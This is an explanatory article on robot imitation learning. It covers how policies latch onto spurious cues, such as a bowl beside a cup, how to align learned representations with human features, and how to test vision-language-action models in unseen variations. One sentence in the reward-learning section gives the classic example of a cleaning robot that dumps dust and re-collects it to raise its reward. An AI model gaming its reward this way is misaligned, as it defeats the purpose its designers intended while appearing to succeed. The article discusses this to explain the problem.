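# Aligning a robot's learned representation with human reasoning so that it works in unseen variations of a task

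## How robots learn tasks from people

In imitation learning, a person teaches a robot a task by demonstrating it instead of programming each movement. The person performs the task several times, usually by moving the robot itself, and a learning algorithm fits a rule that reproduces the person's actions. The rule often works in scenes like those in the demonstrations but fails in others. One common cause is that the rule depends on something that merely happened to be present during the demonstrations. Representation alignment is a proposed remedy in which researchers try to make the robot's internal summary of a scene contain what the person took into account and as little else as possible.

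### Demonstrations, policies and rewards

A person demonstrates a task by steering the robot with a controller (teleoperation) or by guiding its arm by hand, while the robot records the demonstration. *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez et al., 2025), a method for teaching a robot arm from camera images, represents each recorded moment as a triple $(x, y, u)$, where $x$ is the state of the arm (such as its joint angles), $y$ is the camera images, and $u$ is the action (such as the speed of each joint).

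A policy is the learned rule that maps what the robot observes to what it does. The simplest way to learn one is behaviour cloning, which *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) defines as supervised learning on pairs of states and expert actions. The algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ to bring $\pi_\theta(x, y)$ as close as possible to the expert's action $u$ for every triple $(x, y, u)$ in the data. It does not use the purpose of the action. *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* (Bobu and Peng, 2022) describes another well-known weakness of cloned policies. Once the robot drifts a little from the situations in the demonstrations, it has no example to copy, so its next action is worse and the errors compound.

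Reward learning is less direct than cloning. The algorithm infers from human input a score for behaviour, called the reward, and the robot then looks for the policy that collects the most reward. The input can be demonstrations (many papers then call the method inverse reinforcement learning), corrections made during a motion, or choices between two motions. *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2024), a review of more than 100 papers, compares the two approaches. Cloning needs no theory of how people behave, but it copies their mistakes along with their skill and transfers poorly when situations change. A reward partly captures why a behaviour was good, so it is more likely to work in new scenes, but learning it requires a lot of data and an assumption about how people's input relates to what they want.

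Reward learning can still go wrong if the robot's summary of the scene is poor. Bobu and colleagues use the old example of a cleaning robot rewarded for the amount of dust it picks up. Its best strategy is to dump the dust on the floor and sweep it up again, because the reward counts only the dust collected and doesn't penalize putting it back.

That summary is the robot's representation. In many systems an encoder, typically a neural network, turns the camera images and joint angles into a much shorter list of numbers, $\phi = f_\psi(x, y)$, and another part of the policy computes the action from that list, $u = \pi_\theta(x, \phi)$. A reward can also take $\phi$ as its input. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the input size in *VLA Foundry* (2026), a framework for training robot models, contains about 150,000 numbers, while six are enough for the position and orientation of a cup. If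 the designer trains the encoder and the action part together on demonstrations, the only requirement on $\phi$ is that it helps reproduce the demonstrated actions, so it can contain any information that achieves this.

### The cup and the bowl

Suppose a person wants a robot arm to pick up a coffee cup from a kitchen counter and put it under the coffee machine. The person guides the arm through the motion several times, with the cup in a different place each time. Out of habit, the person always leaves a bowl just to the left of the cup, but ignores it during the task.

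Dai and colleagues, who give this example, point out that more than one rule fits these recordings. The robot could go to the cup, or it could go to the spot just right of the bowl. Its encoder could also output the cup's position but compute it from the bowl's position. With any of these rules, the robot picks up the cup in every training scene. More demonstrations of the same kind don't help, because the bowl is in the same place relative to the cup in each of them. For simple linear policies, infinitely many rules provably fit the data perfectly.

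Which rule the robot has learned makes no difference as long as the bowl stays beside the cup. But Dai and colleagues trained existing methods on the coffee task and found that the robot could end up focusing on the bowl, and then fail to make coffee once the bowl was gone.

A feature is one measurable aspect of a scene, such as the position of the cup, the position of the bowl, or the distance between the cup and a laptop. Human features are the ones the person's decisions in the task depend on. For the reach towards the cup, these are the cup's position and orientation. The bowl's position is a spurious cue, because it accompanies the right action in the training data but does not determine it. Causal confusion occurs when a learned policy relies on such a cue instead of what drove the demonstrator's action. An unseen variation is the same task with positions, objects, backgrounds or wording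 that training did not cover, such as the counter without the bowl. The generalisation gap is the success rate in familiar scenes minus the success rate in unseen variations.

The idea of causal confusion goes back to *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* divides the contents of an observation into causes, which affect what the expert does, and nuisance variables, which do not, such as a dashboard light in its driving example. The learner does not know in advance which is which. A policy that relies on nuisance variables can have a low error on its training data and can even predict the expert's actions in recordings held back from training. It fails when it takes over the controls, because its own actions then influence what it observes next, and the old correlations need not hold. A good score on held-back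 demonstrations therefore gives very little evidence of whether a robot relies on causes or nuisance variables.

### Four forms of representation

Bobu and colleagues sort robots' representations into four types: raw observations, lists of features, learned embeddings and graphs. Each requires human effort, but in different parts of the process.

A robot can learn directly from its raw observations. These include everything the person attends to, provided the sensors pick it up, but also details that don't matter to the task. According to Bobu and colleagues, a robot that learns this way can need thousands of demonstrations per task to perform well over a wide range of scenes. In a kitchen, the person would have to demonstrate the task with a bowl on the left, on the right, at the far end of the counter and absent, and then vary the lighting and the other crockery in the same way. Some kinds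 of input are easier to give than demonstrations, such as a comparison between two motions or an example of the desired end state. Other methods reuse data from many earlier tasks, but someone has to anticipate what kinds of task will come up.

Writing a list of named features takes thought rather than a large volume of data. Each feature is a function that takes the observations and returns one number, such as the gripper's distance from the table, the cup's tilt, or the cup's distance from the laptop. If the list includes the cup's position but not the bowl's, the demonstrations are no longer ambiguous. However, someone has to write the list, and Bobu and Peng consider it impossible to name everything a person might care about. If a demonstrator carries the cup in a wide arc to keep it away from a laptop, and the list has no feature for the laptop, the learning algorithm may treat the arc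 as an error in the demonstration. Unnecessary features also do harm, because they reintroduce spurious cues. People can teach a robot a new feature by labelling scenes with its value, but this takes many labels, and people are notoriously imprecise at giving such numbers.

An embedding is a short vector that a neural network computes from the observations. The designer chooses its length but doesn't name its entries. Many designers train the network without human labels, on a stand-in task such as reconstructing the camera image from the vector or predicting what the camera will see next. This requires nothing from the end user, but the designer has to invent a good stand-in task instead of naming features. A network that must reconstruct the whole counter has to keep track of the bowl as well as the cup, and the task doesn't mark either as more important. Alternatively, people can supervise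 the embedding itself, by labelling examples or by doing an exercise from which the algorithm can infer what they attend to. This takes their time but makes the vector more likely to capture what matters to them.

The last form is a graph. In one common version, the nodes are objects and the edges are relations between them, so the graph might contain "cup on counter" and "bowl beside cup". People can read such a graph, and researchers can test how a single component affects the robot's behaviour. However, graphs are laborious to build and keep up to date. The number of possible edges grows with the square of the number of objects (ten objects already make 45 pairs), and any object that nobody thought to include is missing. A graph can also correctly show that the bowl is beside the cup without showing whether this matters for picking the cup up.

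How close any of these comes to the person's own view of the task is a matter of degree. Representation alignment, as a quantity, is high when a simple calculation recovers the human features from the robot's representation and there is little irrelevant content left over. Few researchers have measured it. Bobu and colleagues found three studies that did, none of which included graphs:

- One study compared raw observations with a list of features that people had taught the robot one at a time. The list had a third of the alignment error, but when the learned features were noisy the advantage vanished.
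- Another found that an embedding trained partly on human task data could be as much as 60% better aligned than raw observations.
- In the remaining study, embeddings that people had supervised came out ahead in most cases. Unsupervised ones beat raw observations only if they had separated the relevant factors well enough, and were otherwise significantly worse.

This limited evidence suggests that the effort people put into structure is useful when the structure is right, but can be wasted otherwise.

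### Vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large pretrained policy that takes images and an instruction and outputs robot actions. Google introduced the term in July 2023 with its RT-2 model. As Lee explains in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (2026), RT-2 took a camera image and a request, such as to move a Coke can to a photograph of Taylor Swift, and output a row of numbers specifying the gripper's target position, angle and degree of opening. The arm moved a few inches, the camera took a new image, and the cycle repeated, often dozens of times for one task. RT-2's robot data came from people who had teleoperated 13 robots more than 130,000 times over 17 months.

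Developers in 2026 mostly follow this recipe. They take a model that has already learned from images and text on the web and train it further on robot data. *VLA Foundry* includes a model built from scratch, starting with a language model, then adding images and finally a component that outputs actions. The data has changed most. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) describe a model of about five billion parameters from the company Physical Intelligence. They trained it on demonstrations, failed attempts, robots' autonomous runs, videos of people and material from the web. They included labels for speed, quality and mistakes so that the bad examples would not undermine what the model learned from the good ones. Developers then often adapt a VLA to a particular robot or task. In the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kadam and Parsa (2026) note that about 50 demonstrations are enough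 for this in several systems, and that some developers continue with reinforcement learning, in which the robot improves through its own trials.

Videos of people pose an added difficulty because human hands look and move differently from robot grippers. The phrase "human-robot alignment" often refers to matching videos of humans with videos of robots, as Zhu, Yuan and colleagues do in *HARP-VLA* (2026). This is a different problem from matching the features behind a person's decisions.

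A VLA's representation is an embedding, so people can't tell by inspecting it whether it tracks the cup or the bowl. Scaling up has not resolved this question, as Kadam and Parsa report that some VLAs with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene. They also cover newer designs that predict future camera images along with actions, and mention Google's Gemini 4 models, which control robot arms by writing and running code.

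Some VLAs write out text before they act, such as a plan, the next subtask or the location of an object. Engineers call this embodied chain-of-thought. Dai and colleagues use "human reasoning" more broadly, to mean the features that affect a person's decision, whether or not the person could put them into words. These include visual cues that people use without being aware of it. When someone reaches for a cup, its position is part of their reasoning because they would reach somewhere else if it moved. They would reach for the same place if only a bowl nearby moved, so a robot that prints "pick up the cup" but steers by the bowl does not match their reasoning.

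Dai and colleagues make the simplifying assumption that people act on a small, definite set of features. Bobu and colleagues assume the same, and cite work in psychology and neuroscience as evidence that people concentrate on what a task requires and often ignore the rest.

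## Why matching human features should help

### The brake light

The case for matching human features goes back to a driving example in the 2019 paper *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*. Two policies learn to imitate the same driver. One receives an image of the road and the dashboard, and the other receives the same image with the dashboard blacked out. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Both policies reproduce the recorded actions closely, but only the one without the dashboard drives well on the road. The other has learned to brake when the light is on. The light comes on only after the car brakes, so this policy does not stop for a pedestrian in the road.

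Extra information can, surprisingly, make a policy worse. De Haan and colleagues tested this effect in five simulated tasks: driving a car up a hill (MountainCar), controlling a hopping robot (Hopper), and playing the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In one version of each task, the policy also received the expert's previous action, either as an extra number or as a symbol drawn on the game screen. The other version replaced the number with random noise or left out the symbol. Both versions used the same demonstrations and network design. All the policies predicted expert actions held back from training almost perfectly. Policies without the previous action approached the expert's score as the number of demonstrations grew, while those with it needed many more demonstrations or never caught up. In Pong, the policy that received the previous action predicted the expert's actions more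 accurately than the other policy but played worse.

The paper also reproduces driving results from an earlier study by Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A policy that received the car's recent positions predicted held-out actions better than one that didn't. But it needed 2.9 interventions on average versus 1.3, and had 6.5 collisions versus 3.4, though the margins of error were wide.

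In 2019, de Haan's team proposed a remedy that did not involve asking anyone for reasons. They trained a single policy with an on/off switch for each input, giving $2^n$ possible settings for $n$ inputs. They ran the policy with various settings and kept the switches that went with high scores. In MountainCar and Hopper, this identified the true causes within tens of attempts. They also tried asking the expert what to do in situations where different settings led to different actions, which worked in those two tasks but not in the Atari games.

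The search was tested under easy conditions. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020), a follow-up on policies that repeat their own last action, notes that the environments were simplified and that the experimenters had added the misleading cue. The search also needs each input to represent one thing. When de Haan's team replaced MountainCar's three inputs with mixtures of them, the score after expert queries fell from −140 to −165.

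Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, objected to the word "causal" because the policies in these tests could observe every relevant variable, which left no hidden common cause. With unlimited data covering every situation and a policy class that can express the expert's rule, behaviour cloning finds the right policy. They blamed the failures on limited data or an unsuitable policy class, made worse by feedback. For example, if a driving policy brakes by mistake, its next input shows that the car has just braked, so it keeps braking. The robot then meets situations that differ from those in its training data, which statisticians call covariate shift.

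For the cup and the bowl, this dispute is mostly about terminology. Spencer and colleagues' guarantee does not apply because it requires data that covers every situation, and the coffee demonstrations never show the bowl away from the cup.

The cue that de Haan's team studied may matter less now. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (2025) tested diffusion policies, which produce actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers. On three simulated tasks, the policies' actions depended less on earlier actions than the demonstrators' did. Other cues still cause trouble. In *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025), a two-armed robot that had learned to pass a cube from one arm to the other did drastically worse after a mild change to its surroundings. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) call such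 failures "a standing hazard of imitation learning" in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*. They list policies misled by stray objects, policies that tie actions to a camera's viewpoint, and VLAs that barely react to changes in the instruction.

### Many rules fit the same demonstrations

Dai and colleagues use a linear policy to show how the bowl can mislead a robot. Each row of a matrix $Z$ holds everything the robot senses at one recorded moment (its arm state and camera image), and $U$ holds the person's actions at those moments. The person follows the rule $U = ZW^*$ without error, where $W^*$ is a set of weights. The robot must find weights that reproduce $U$.

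Suppose there is a non-zero $V$ with $ZV = 0$. Mathematicians say that such a $V$ lies in the null space of $Z$. Then

$$Z(W^* + V) = ZW^* + ZV = U + 0 = U,$$

so the weights $W^* + V$ fit the demonstrations as perfectly as the true ones. The same goes for $W^* + 2V$, $W^* - V$ and so on without end. In a new scene with observations $z$, the robot's action differs from the person's by $zV$. If the old correlations still hold, $zV$ is zero and nobody notices. Otherwise the robot makes an error, whose size depends on which of the many solutions training happened to produce.

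Dividing the policy into an encoder $\psi$ and an action part $\theta$ doesn't help, because the demonstrations constrain only their product $W = \psi\theta$.

A null space exists only when one input is an exact linear combination of others across the whole dataset, so Dai and colleagues are too broad in saying that any non-zero correlation between the inputs creates one. If the bowl is usually but not always beside the cup, and the demonstrations are free of errors, the weights are still unique. However, a null space is hard to avoid with camera images. If each image contains about 150,000 numbers, there is a null space whenever the dataset has fewer recorded moments than that, even if nothing on the counter is correlated with anything else.

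Now for some numbers. Let $c$ be the cup's position along the counter in centimetres. Let $b$ be the bowl's position, shifted by its usual distance from the cup so that $b = c$ in every demonstration. The gripper should go to $c$, and the robot learns a rule of the form

$$\hat{u} = w_c\,c + w_b\,b.$$

In training this equals $(w_c + w_b)\,c$, so any two weights that sum to 1 are perfect. Here are four such rules, with the cup at 30 cm throughout:

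| Weight on cup | Weight on bowl | Gripper goes to, in training | Gripper goes to, with the bowl moved 10 cm further along |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 30 cm | 30 cm |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 30 cm | 35 cm |
| 0 | 1 | 30 cm | 40 cm |
| 2 | −1 | 30 cm | 20 cm |

A standard training method sets both weights to 0.5. Gradient descent adjusts each weight in proportion to its input, and here the two inputs are always equal, so weights that both start at zero grow equally until they sum to 1. More generally, *Fit without fear* (2021) explains that gradient descent from zero on a linear model converges to the minimum-norm solution, the one whose squared weights have the smallest sum. That sum is 0.5 for equal weights and 1 for the person's rule. Ordinary training therefore doesn't lead to the person's rule even in this tiny example, and a bowl 10 cm out of place sends the gripper 5 cm off.

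### Breaking the correlation

If the person tells the robot that only the cup matters, then $w_b = 0$ and therefore $w_c = 1$. This is the simplest form of the argument for matching human features. But one more demonstration can also determine the weights, without any explanation from the person. Suppose the person reaches for the cup at 30 cm while the bowl's input is 40. The rule must also satisfy $30w_c + 40w_b = 30$. Combined with $w_c + w_b = 1$, this gives $10w_b = 0$, so the weights are again 1 and 0. The linear argument therefore favours any information that breaks the correlation, and a person's explanation is only one source of it.

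One explanation can replace many demonstrations. Suppose five other objects always move along with the cup. Each extra demonstration adds at most one independent equation, so the person needs to give at least five, each with the clutter arranged differently. Telling the robot that only the cup matters sets all five objects' weights to zero at once. When the input is thousands of pixels instead of five objects, it is much easier to name the few relevant features than to vary all the irrelevant ones.

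Real demonstrations also contain errors. If the person's aim varies by about 1 cm, one demonstration with the bowl 10 cm out of place determines the bowl's weight only to within about 0.1. The gripper is then typically off by about 1 cm for every 10 cm the bowl moves, which is tolerable for a cup but perhaps not for a plug.

Trained networks can be less responsive to exceptions than this calculation suggests. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, studied classifiers for tasks in which the true feature is enough to get every answer right, and the training data includes some examples where the spurious cue points the wrong way. The classifiers relied on the cue anyway, for two reasons:

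- Fitting a few exceptions takes smaller weights than fitting the whole dataset. A classifier that favours small weights can therefore use the cue for the many ordinary examples and the true feature for the exceptions.
- Early in training, gradient descent puts weight on anything that correlates with the answer. It then removes the excess extremely slowly, roughly in proportion to $1/\ln t$ after training time $t$, and more slowly still when the correlation is strong.

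Nagarajan and colleagues isolated the effect of numbers by taking a balanced set of images and duplicating the ordinary examples until they outnumbered the exceptions by ten to one. Networks trained on this set were more vulnerable to changes in the cue, even though they had seen the same distinct images. These were classifiers rather than robot policies, but the finding suggests that adding one odd demonstration to a large dataset may not be enough.

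Changing the balance of the data can work on a real robot. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a robot had to pull a book off a shelf, horizontally or vertically depending on whether another book lay on top. The demonstrations contained both motions equally often, but each motion appeared mostly with one background colour. A method called Cupid traced the failures to particular demonstrations (horizontal pulls against a white background), and after the dataset was rebalanced, the policy succeeded 84% of the time. Again, nobody had to explain why they pulled the book one way or the other. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) also do without explanations in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*. They vary the system's starting state to work out which inputs to hide from the policy, an approach they applied to two simple simulated control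 tasks.

More data is not always enough, though. Guo and colleagues wanted to correct a large, frozen robot policy with a small network that learns on site whenever a human operator takes over. The network's training target is the operator's action minus the frozen policy's action. If the network also receives the frozen policy's action as an input, it can predict the operator's action and subtract the frozen policy's action from it. It then has to learn the operator's whole behaviour from a few takeovers, and the large policy contributes nothing. They prove that this is an exact solution of the training problem, so extra takeovers cannot rule it out.

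The engineers fixed the problem by withholding the frozen policy's action from the network. They could justify the change because they knew that the operator responds to the scene, not to an action the robot never carried out. That is a fact about human features, but the engineers supplied it, not the operator.

A more general theorem supports representing causes. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves that any agent that performs well under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of how its data is generated. The theorem holds however the agent learned the model, so it does not specifically support using human explanations.

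### How much data a longer representation needs

Dai and colleagues' second argument for matching human features is that people use few of them. They state that the number of samples $N$ needed to learn a linear policy grows exponentially with the number of features $d$, but this doesn't follow from their proof. Exponential growth would be a very strong reason to keep representations short.

The proof measures uncertainty about the learned weights by their entropy. For one action dimension, with demonstration errors of variance $\sigma_\epsilon^2$ and features of variance $\sigma_\phi^2$, their formula amounts to

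$$h = \frac{d}{2}\,\ln\frac{K}{N}, \qquad K = 2\pi e\,\frac{\sigma_\epsilon^2}{\sigma_\phi^2}.$$

The entropy is linear in $d$ and logarithmic in $N$, and Dai and colleagues infer from this that $N$ must be exponential in $d$. Solving for $N$ gives something else:

$$N = K\,e^{-2h/d}.$$

For a target entropy of zero, the formula makes $N$ equal to $K$ whatever the number of features. For a negative target, which means a more precise estimate, $N$ falls as features are added. For a positive target, $N$ rises but never exceeds $K$. $N$ doesn't grow exponentially in any of these cases, and it is absurd that a robot would need less data to estimate more features precisely. The problem is that entropy reflects the volume of the region where the weights plausibly lie, and volumes in different numbers of dimensions can't be compared, just as a length can't be compared with an area.

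A better measure is the expected squared error of the weights. By the same approximation that Dai and colleagues use, each weight has a variance of $\sigma_\epsilon^2 / (N\sigma_\phi^2)$. Adding up $d$ of them gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\theta - \theta\|^2 \approx \frac{d\,\sigma_\epsilon^2}{N\,\sigma_\phi^2}.$$

To keep this error constant, $N$ has to grow in proportion to $d$. Exact results show the same scaling. For normally distributed features, *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (2026) gives a short proof that least squares adds an average of $\sigma_\epsilon^2 d/(N-d-1)$ to the squared prediction error. *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* (Mourtada, 2019) shows that this is close to the best any method can guarantee, whatever the distribution of the features, if nothing is known about the true weights.

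Linear growth is still a good reason to prefer a short representation. By the exact formula, keeping the added error to a tenth of the noise variance takes $11d + 1$ independent samples for $d$ input values. That is 67 for a cup's six numbers for position and orientation, and about 1.65 million for a policy that works directly on 150,000 pixel values. Successive frames of one recording are nearly identical, so they count for much less than independent samples. Exponential growth comes from a different theorem, which allows the rule to be learned to have any smooth shape.

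### A formal definition of alignment

According to these calculations, a representation should be short and contain the right things. Bobu and colleagues turn this into four requirements. The representation should capture everything relevant to the task, leave out what is irrelevant, take people as little time and effort as possible to teach, and be understandable to people.

They then define a score for how well a robot's representation $\phi_R$ aligns with a person's representation $\phi_H$:

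$$\psi(\phi_R, \phi_H) = -\min_F \sum_{s} \left\| F^{\top}\phi_R(o_R) - \phi_H(o_H) \right\|^2 - \lambda \dim(\Phi_R).$$

The robot observes a situation $s$ through its sensors as $o_R$, and the person observes it through their senses as $o_H$. The robot turns its own observation into a representation, and the person does the same with theirs. The matrix $F$ translates the robot's representation into the person's features, and the squared distance measures how far off the translation is. The recovery error is the sum of these squared distances over all situations, using the $F$ that makes the sum smallest. It is zero if the robot's representation contains everything the person uses, in a form that $F$ can extract.

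$F$ has to be linear because of the requirement about effort. A sufficiently complicated function could recover the cup's position from raw pixels, but fitting it would take many labelled examples from people. The last term subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ for every number in the representation, to discourage irrelevant content. Understandability has no term of its own. Bobu and colleagues argue that it takes almost no extra work once a good translation exists, because the robot can show people example scenes labelled with its own estimates of their features.

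The designer chooses $\lambda$, but its value means little on its own. For example, measuring the cup's position in millimetres instead of centimetres multiplies the recovery error by 100 and leaves the penalty unchanged.

### Short representations can still be wrong

The penalty on length does not reliably exclude spurious content, as the coffee example shows. Suppose the person's only feature is the cup's position $c$, and compare three representations: the cup's position alone, the bowl's position alone, and both together. All three recover $c$ without error in the training scenes. The penalty is higher for the third because it has an extra number, but it is the same for the first two. The average of the two positions is as short as either one alone, and gradient descent arrived at that average above.

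Only the recovery error can distinguish these, and only if the sum includes scenes in which the bowl has moved. In a scene where the bowl is 10 cm out of place, using the bowl's position as the cup's gives a squared error of 100, and using the average of the two positions gives 25. Bobu and colleagues' definition is sound because it sums over all situations. But no one can compute the full sum, and a researcher who estimates it from scenes like those in training will give the bowl's position a perfect score.

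Compression has the same limit in image classification. *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) argues that when a linear boundary on the spurious features separates the training labels perfectly, no algorithm can distinguish those features from the true ones. This happens easily with images because they have so many spurious features.

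A good recovery score also doesn't show how the policy uses the representation. A robot that represents both the cup and the bowl has zero recovery error in every scene, but it can still steer by the bowl. Leaving the bowl out of the representation would prevent this, but someone has to know that the bowl is the object to leave out.

### What the argument assumes

The first assumption is that people act only on the features in question. If the person also bends the arm's path slightly to avoid knocking the bowl over, the bowl is also one of their features, and a robot that ignores it will reach without making the detour. The relevant features can also change during a task. The cup's position determines the action until the robot is holding the cup, and then the coffee machine's position does. *What Matters, When?* (2026) therefore examines which visual cues mislead a policy and when the mistake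 begins to affect its behaviour.

People also have to be able to convey the features they use. A demonstrator can easily say "the cup" but may be unable to say how its tilt affects their grip. Any method that relies on words, markers or labels captures only the part of $\phi_H$ that the person can express through them. If the person leaves out a feature they use, a robot forced to ignore everything they didn't express does worse than one free to find the missing feature in the data.

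The robot also has to be able to perceive what the person perceived. Suppose a person feels from a cup's weight that it is full and carries it more slowly, while the robot has only a camera and the cup is opaque. Then no $F$ can recover the feature, because it isn't in $o_R$. This is the one case in which Spencer and colleagues agree that a real hidden cause exists and that cloning would perform poorly even with unlimited data. Even a perfect explanation from the person would not help unless someone also gave the robot a way to sense the weight.

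Even when all of this holds, the person's features are correct only by definition, and a robot with a different body or different sensors may do better with other features.

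## Testing whether a robot relies on the wrong cue

To find out whether a robot uses the cup or the bowl to guide its movements, researchers can test it in scenes where the two cues would lead to different movements. Held-out demonstrations can't show which cue it uses, because both cues lead to the same movements in all of them. Researchers should run the test before any attempt at alignment, to see whether the robot relies on the bowl at all, and again afterwards in the same scenes.

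### Setting up the test

The test starts with a list of candidate cues: everything that accompanied the right action in the demonstrations. For a task involving a cup on a kitchen counter, these include nearby objects, the cup's usual spot, its colour, the background, the camera angle, the arm's starting pose and the wording of the instruction. Anything that varied freely during the demonstrations can come off the list.

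Experimenters can create a correlation deliberately to see whether a model trained with a given method learns to rely on it. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, did this with the camera angle in LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm. During training, the camera showed one group of tasks only from the left and another only from the right. At test, they swapped the sides. An ordinary vision-language-action model (VLA) never completed the task in its instruction. That alone could mean it can't work from an unfamiliar angle, so they also measured how often it carried out a task paired with that angle in training. This "shortcut degree" was 0.73. In a similar test on a real robot, with the target's colour tied to the viewpoint, the ordinary VLA followed the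 command in 29.7% of trials and the misleading cue in 47.2%.

If someone else has already trained the robot, experimenters can't choose the correlations, but they can still break the ones they suspect. They need to move the target and the cue separately. Suppose someone moves the cup, the bowl or both by 10 cm. The gripper's destination then shifts by a different amount depending on what the robot has learned:

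| What moves by 10 cm | Robot follows the cup | Robot follows the bowl | Robot averages the two | Robot repeats one fixed motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup only | 10 cm | 0 cm | 5 cm | 0 cm |
| Bowl only | 0 cm | 10 cm | 5 cm | 0 cm |
| Both together | 10 cm | 10 cm | 10 cm | 0 cm |

Moving both together preserves the correlation from training, so it can only show whether the robot is repeating a fixed motion. These distances are more informative than success rates, because a gripper that lands 5 cm from the cup and one that lands 10 cm away both fail to grasp it.

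Another way to separate cues is to add decoys that share one property with the target. *What Matters, When?* reports this test on a policy that had learned two simulated pick-and-place tasks and succeeded 98.5% and 99.7% of the time in clean scenes. With a mixture of decoy objects and containers, success fell to 39.5% and 14.0%. The paper also measured each stage of the trials separately. With three decoys of the target's colour, the robot picked up the right object only 39.2% of the time, but then lifted and placed it almost as reliably as before, so the failure was mainly in choosing the object. Decoy containers of the right shape did not impair picking but reduced correct placement to 33.9%.

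A skill can also be correlated with an object in training. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues, 2026) trained robots to rotate a carrot and to move a banana back by 5 cm, then told them to rotate the banana. Two existing VLAs that were almost perfect on the trained pairs failed to transfer the skill.

### What to measure

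The main yardstick is success in unseen variations, because that is what the user of the robot cares about. The generalisation gap adds a comparison with familiar scenes. To judge an alignment method, let $F$ be the success rate in familiar scenes and $U$ the success rate in unseen ones, with subscript 0 for the robot without the method and 1 for the robot with it. The gap has narrowed by

$$\Delta = (F_0 - U_0) - (F_1 - U_1).$$

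A smaller gap isn't always better, since a robot that always fails has a gap of zero. In a milder case, Kim and colleagues' method was compared with an existing policy, OpenVLA-OFT, under changed lighting. Their method had a smaller gap (12.2 points versus 18.5) but succeeded less often (69.4% versus 76.8%), because its success rate in familiar scenes was lower. Any report of $\Delta$ should therefore include all four success rates.

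Four rates also mean four sources of chance error. If the trials are independent, with $n$ trials in each cell and success rates $p_i$, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}(\Delta) = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{4} \frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{n}}.$$

When success rates are near 50%, each $p_i(1-p_i)$ is about 0.25, so the standard error is $1/\sqrt{n}$. With 50 trials per cell, or 200 in total, the standard error is about 14 percentage points, and the gap would have to change by about 28 points for the change to be significant in the usual 95% test. With 20 trials per cell, which is common on physical robots, the standard error is 22 points. Reducing it to 5 points takes 400 trials per cell. The error is smaller when success rates are near 0 or 100%, but a small real-robot study can generally detect only a very large change in the gap.

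The formula also accounts only for chance variation between individual trials. Two training runs with different random seeds can produce policies of different quality, so the experimenters need to train each method several times.

Running both policies on identical scenes makes it easier to detect a difference between them with the same number of trials. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) compares policies this way on 1,506 tasks. Under camera changes, one version of a new method succeeded on 71 tasks where its baseline failed, and failed on 9 where the baseline succeeded. Two equally good policies would almost never produce such a lopsided split. For another version, the split was 31 to 28, which is no evidence of a difference.

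### Ruling out other explanations

An alignment method takes time that people could have spent giving more demonstrations. If marking the important objects takes ten minutes and a demonstration takes one, a fair test compares the aligned robot with one trained on ten extra demonstrations. The person giving those demonstrations should be free to move the bowl between them, since even one demonstration with the bowl out of place can help a lot.

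Some methods also generate extra training data, such as altered images, which may help by itself. Kim and colleagues checked this by training an ordinary policy on the same extra data as their own policy. The two were almost equal in familiar scenes (82.0% and 81.6%). With changed cameras, lighting, backgrounds and image noise, the ordinary policy averaged 38.2% and theirs 69.1%, so the extra data explains little of the difference.

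The most telling control replaces the human input with a generic or scrambled version, such as markers on random objects, and leaves everything else unchanged. If the robot improves just as much, the person's reasons did not cause the improvement. A study of software that answers questions about images shows why this control is needed. In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) examined two methods that used cues from people to train a model to look at the relevant parts of an image. These raised test accuracy from 40.1% to 48.2% and 49.1%. Training the model to look at irrelevant regions gave 48.0% and 49.2%, and random regions did equally well. The model had a habit of guessing the usual answer to each type of question, which raised its accuracy on the training set but lowered it on the test set. Shrestha and colleagues concluded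 that the extra training worked by disrupting this habit.

Scrambling can lower accuracy. In *Attention in Reasoning* (2022), replacing a similar model's attention with random attention lowered accuracy by 7.39%, while correct attention raised it by 8.00%. But the experiment changed where the model attended, not the human cues it learned from, so the result shows that attention matters but not that people's cues improve it.

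### Three benchmarks

Most of the recent evidence on how VLAs perform in unseen variations comes from modified versions of LIBERO. Researchers typically use 40 of its tasks, with 50 demonstrations each. The standard test repeats the training tasks with barely visible shifts in the objects' positions, so a LIBERO score roughly measures success in familiar scenes.

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, changed seven things one at a time: the layout of the objects, the camera, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background and the image noise. Some of the policies they tested fell from about 95% to below 30%. Newer systems do better. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboSeed*, trained a VLA called ABot-M0 on LIBERO and then ran it on all 10,030 LIBERO-Plus variants without further training. *ΔWAM* (2026) gives results for many other policies,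 including π0.5, an earlier model from Physical Intelligence, and X-VLA, a smaller model:

| Success rate (%) | ABot-M0 | π0.5 | X-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard LIBERO | 96.75 | 96.9 | 98.1 |
| Changed background | 94.05 | 94.6 | 96.0 |
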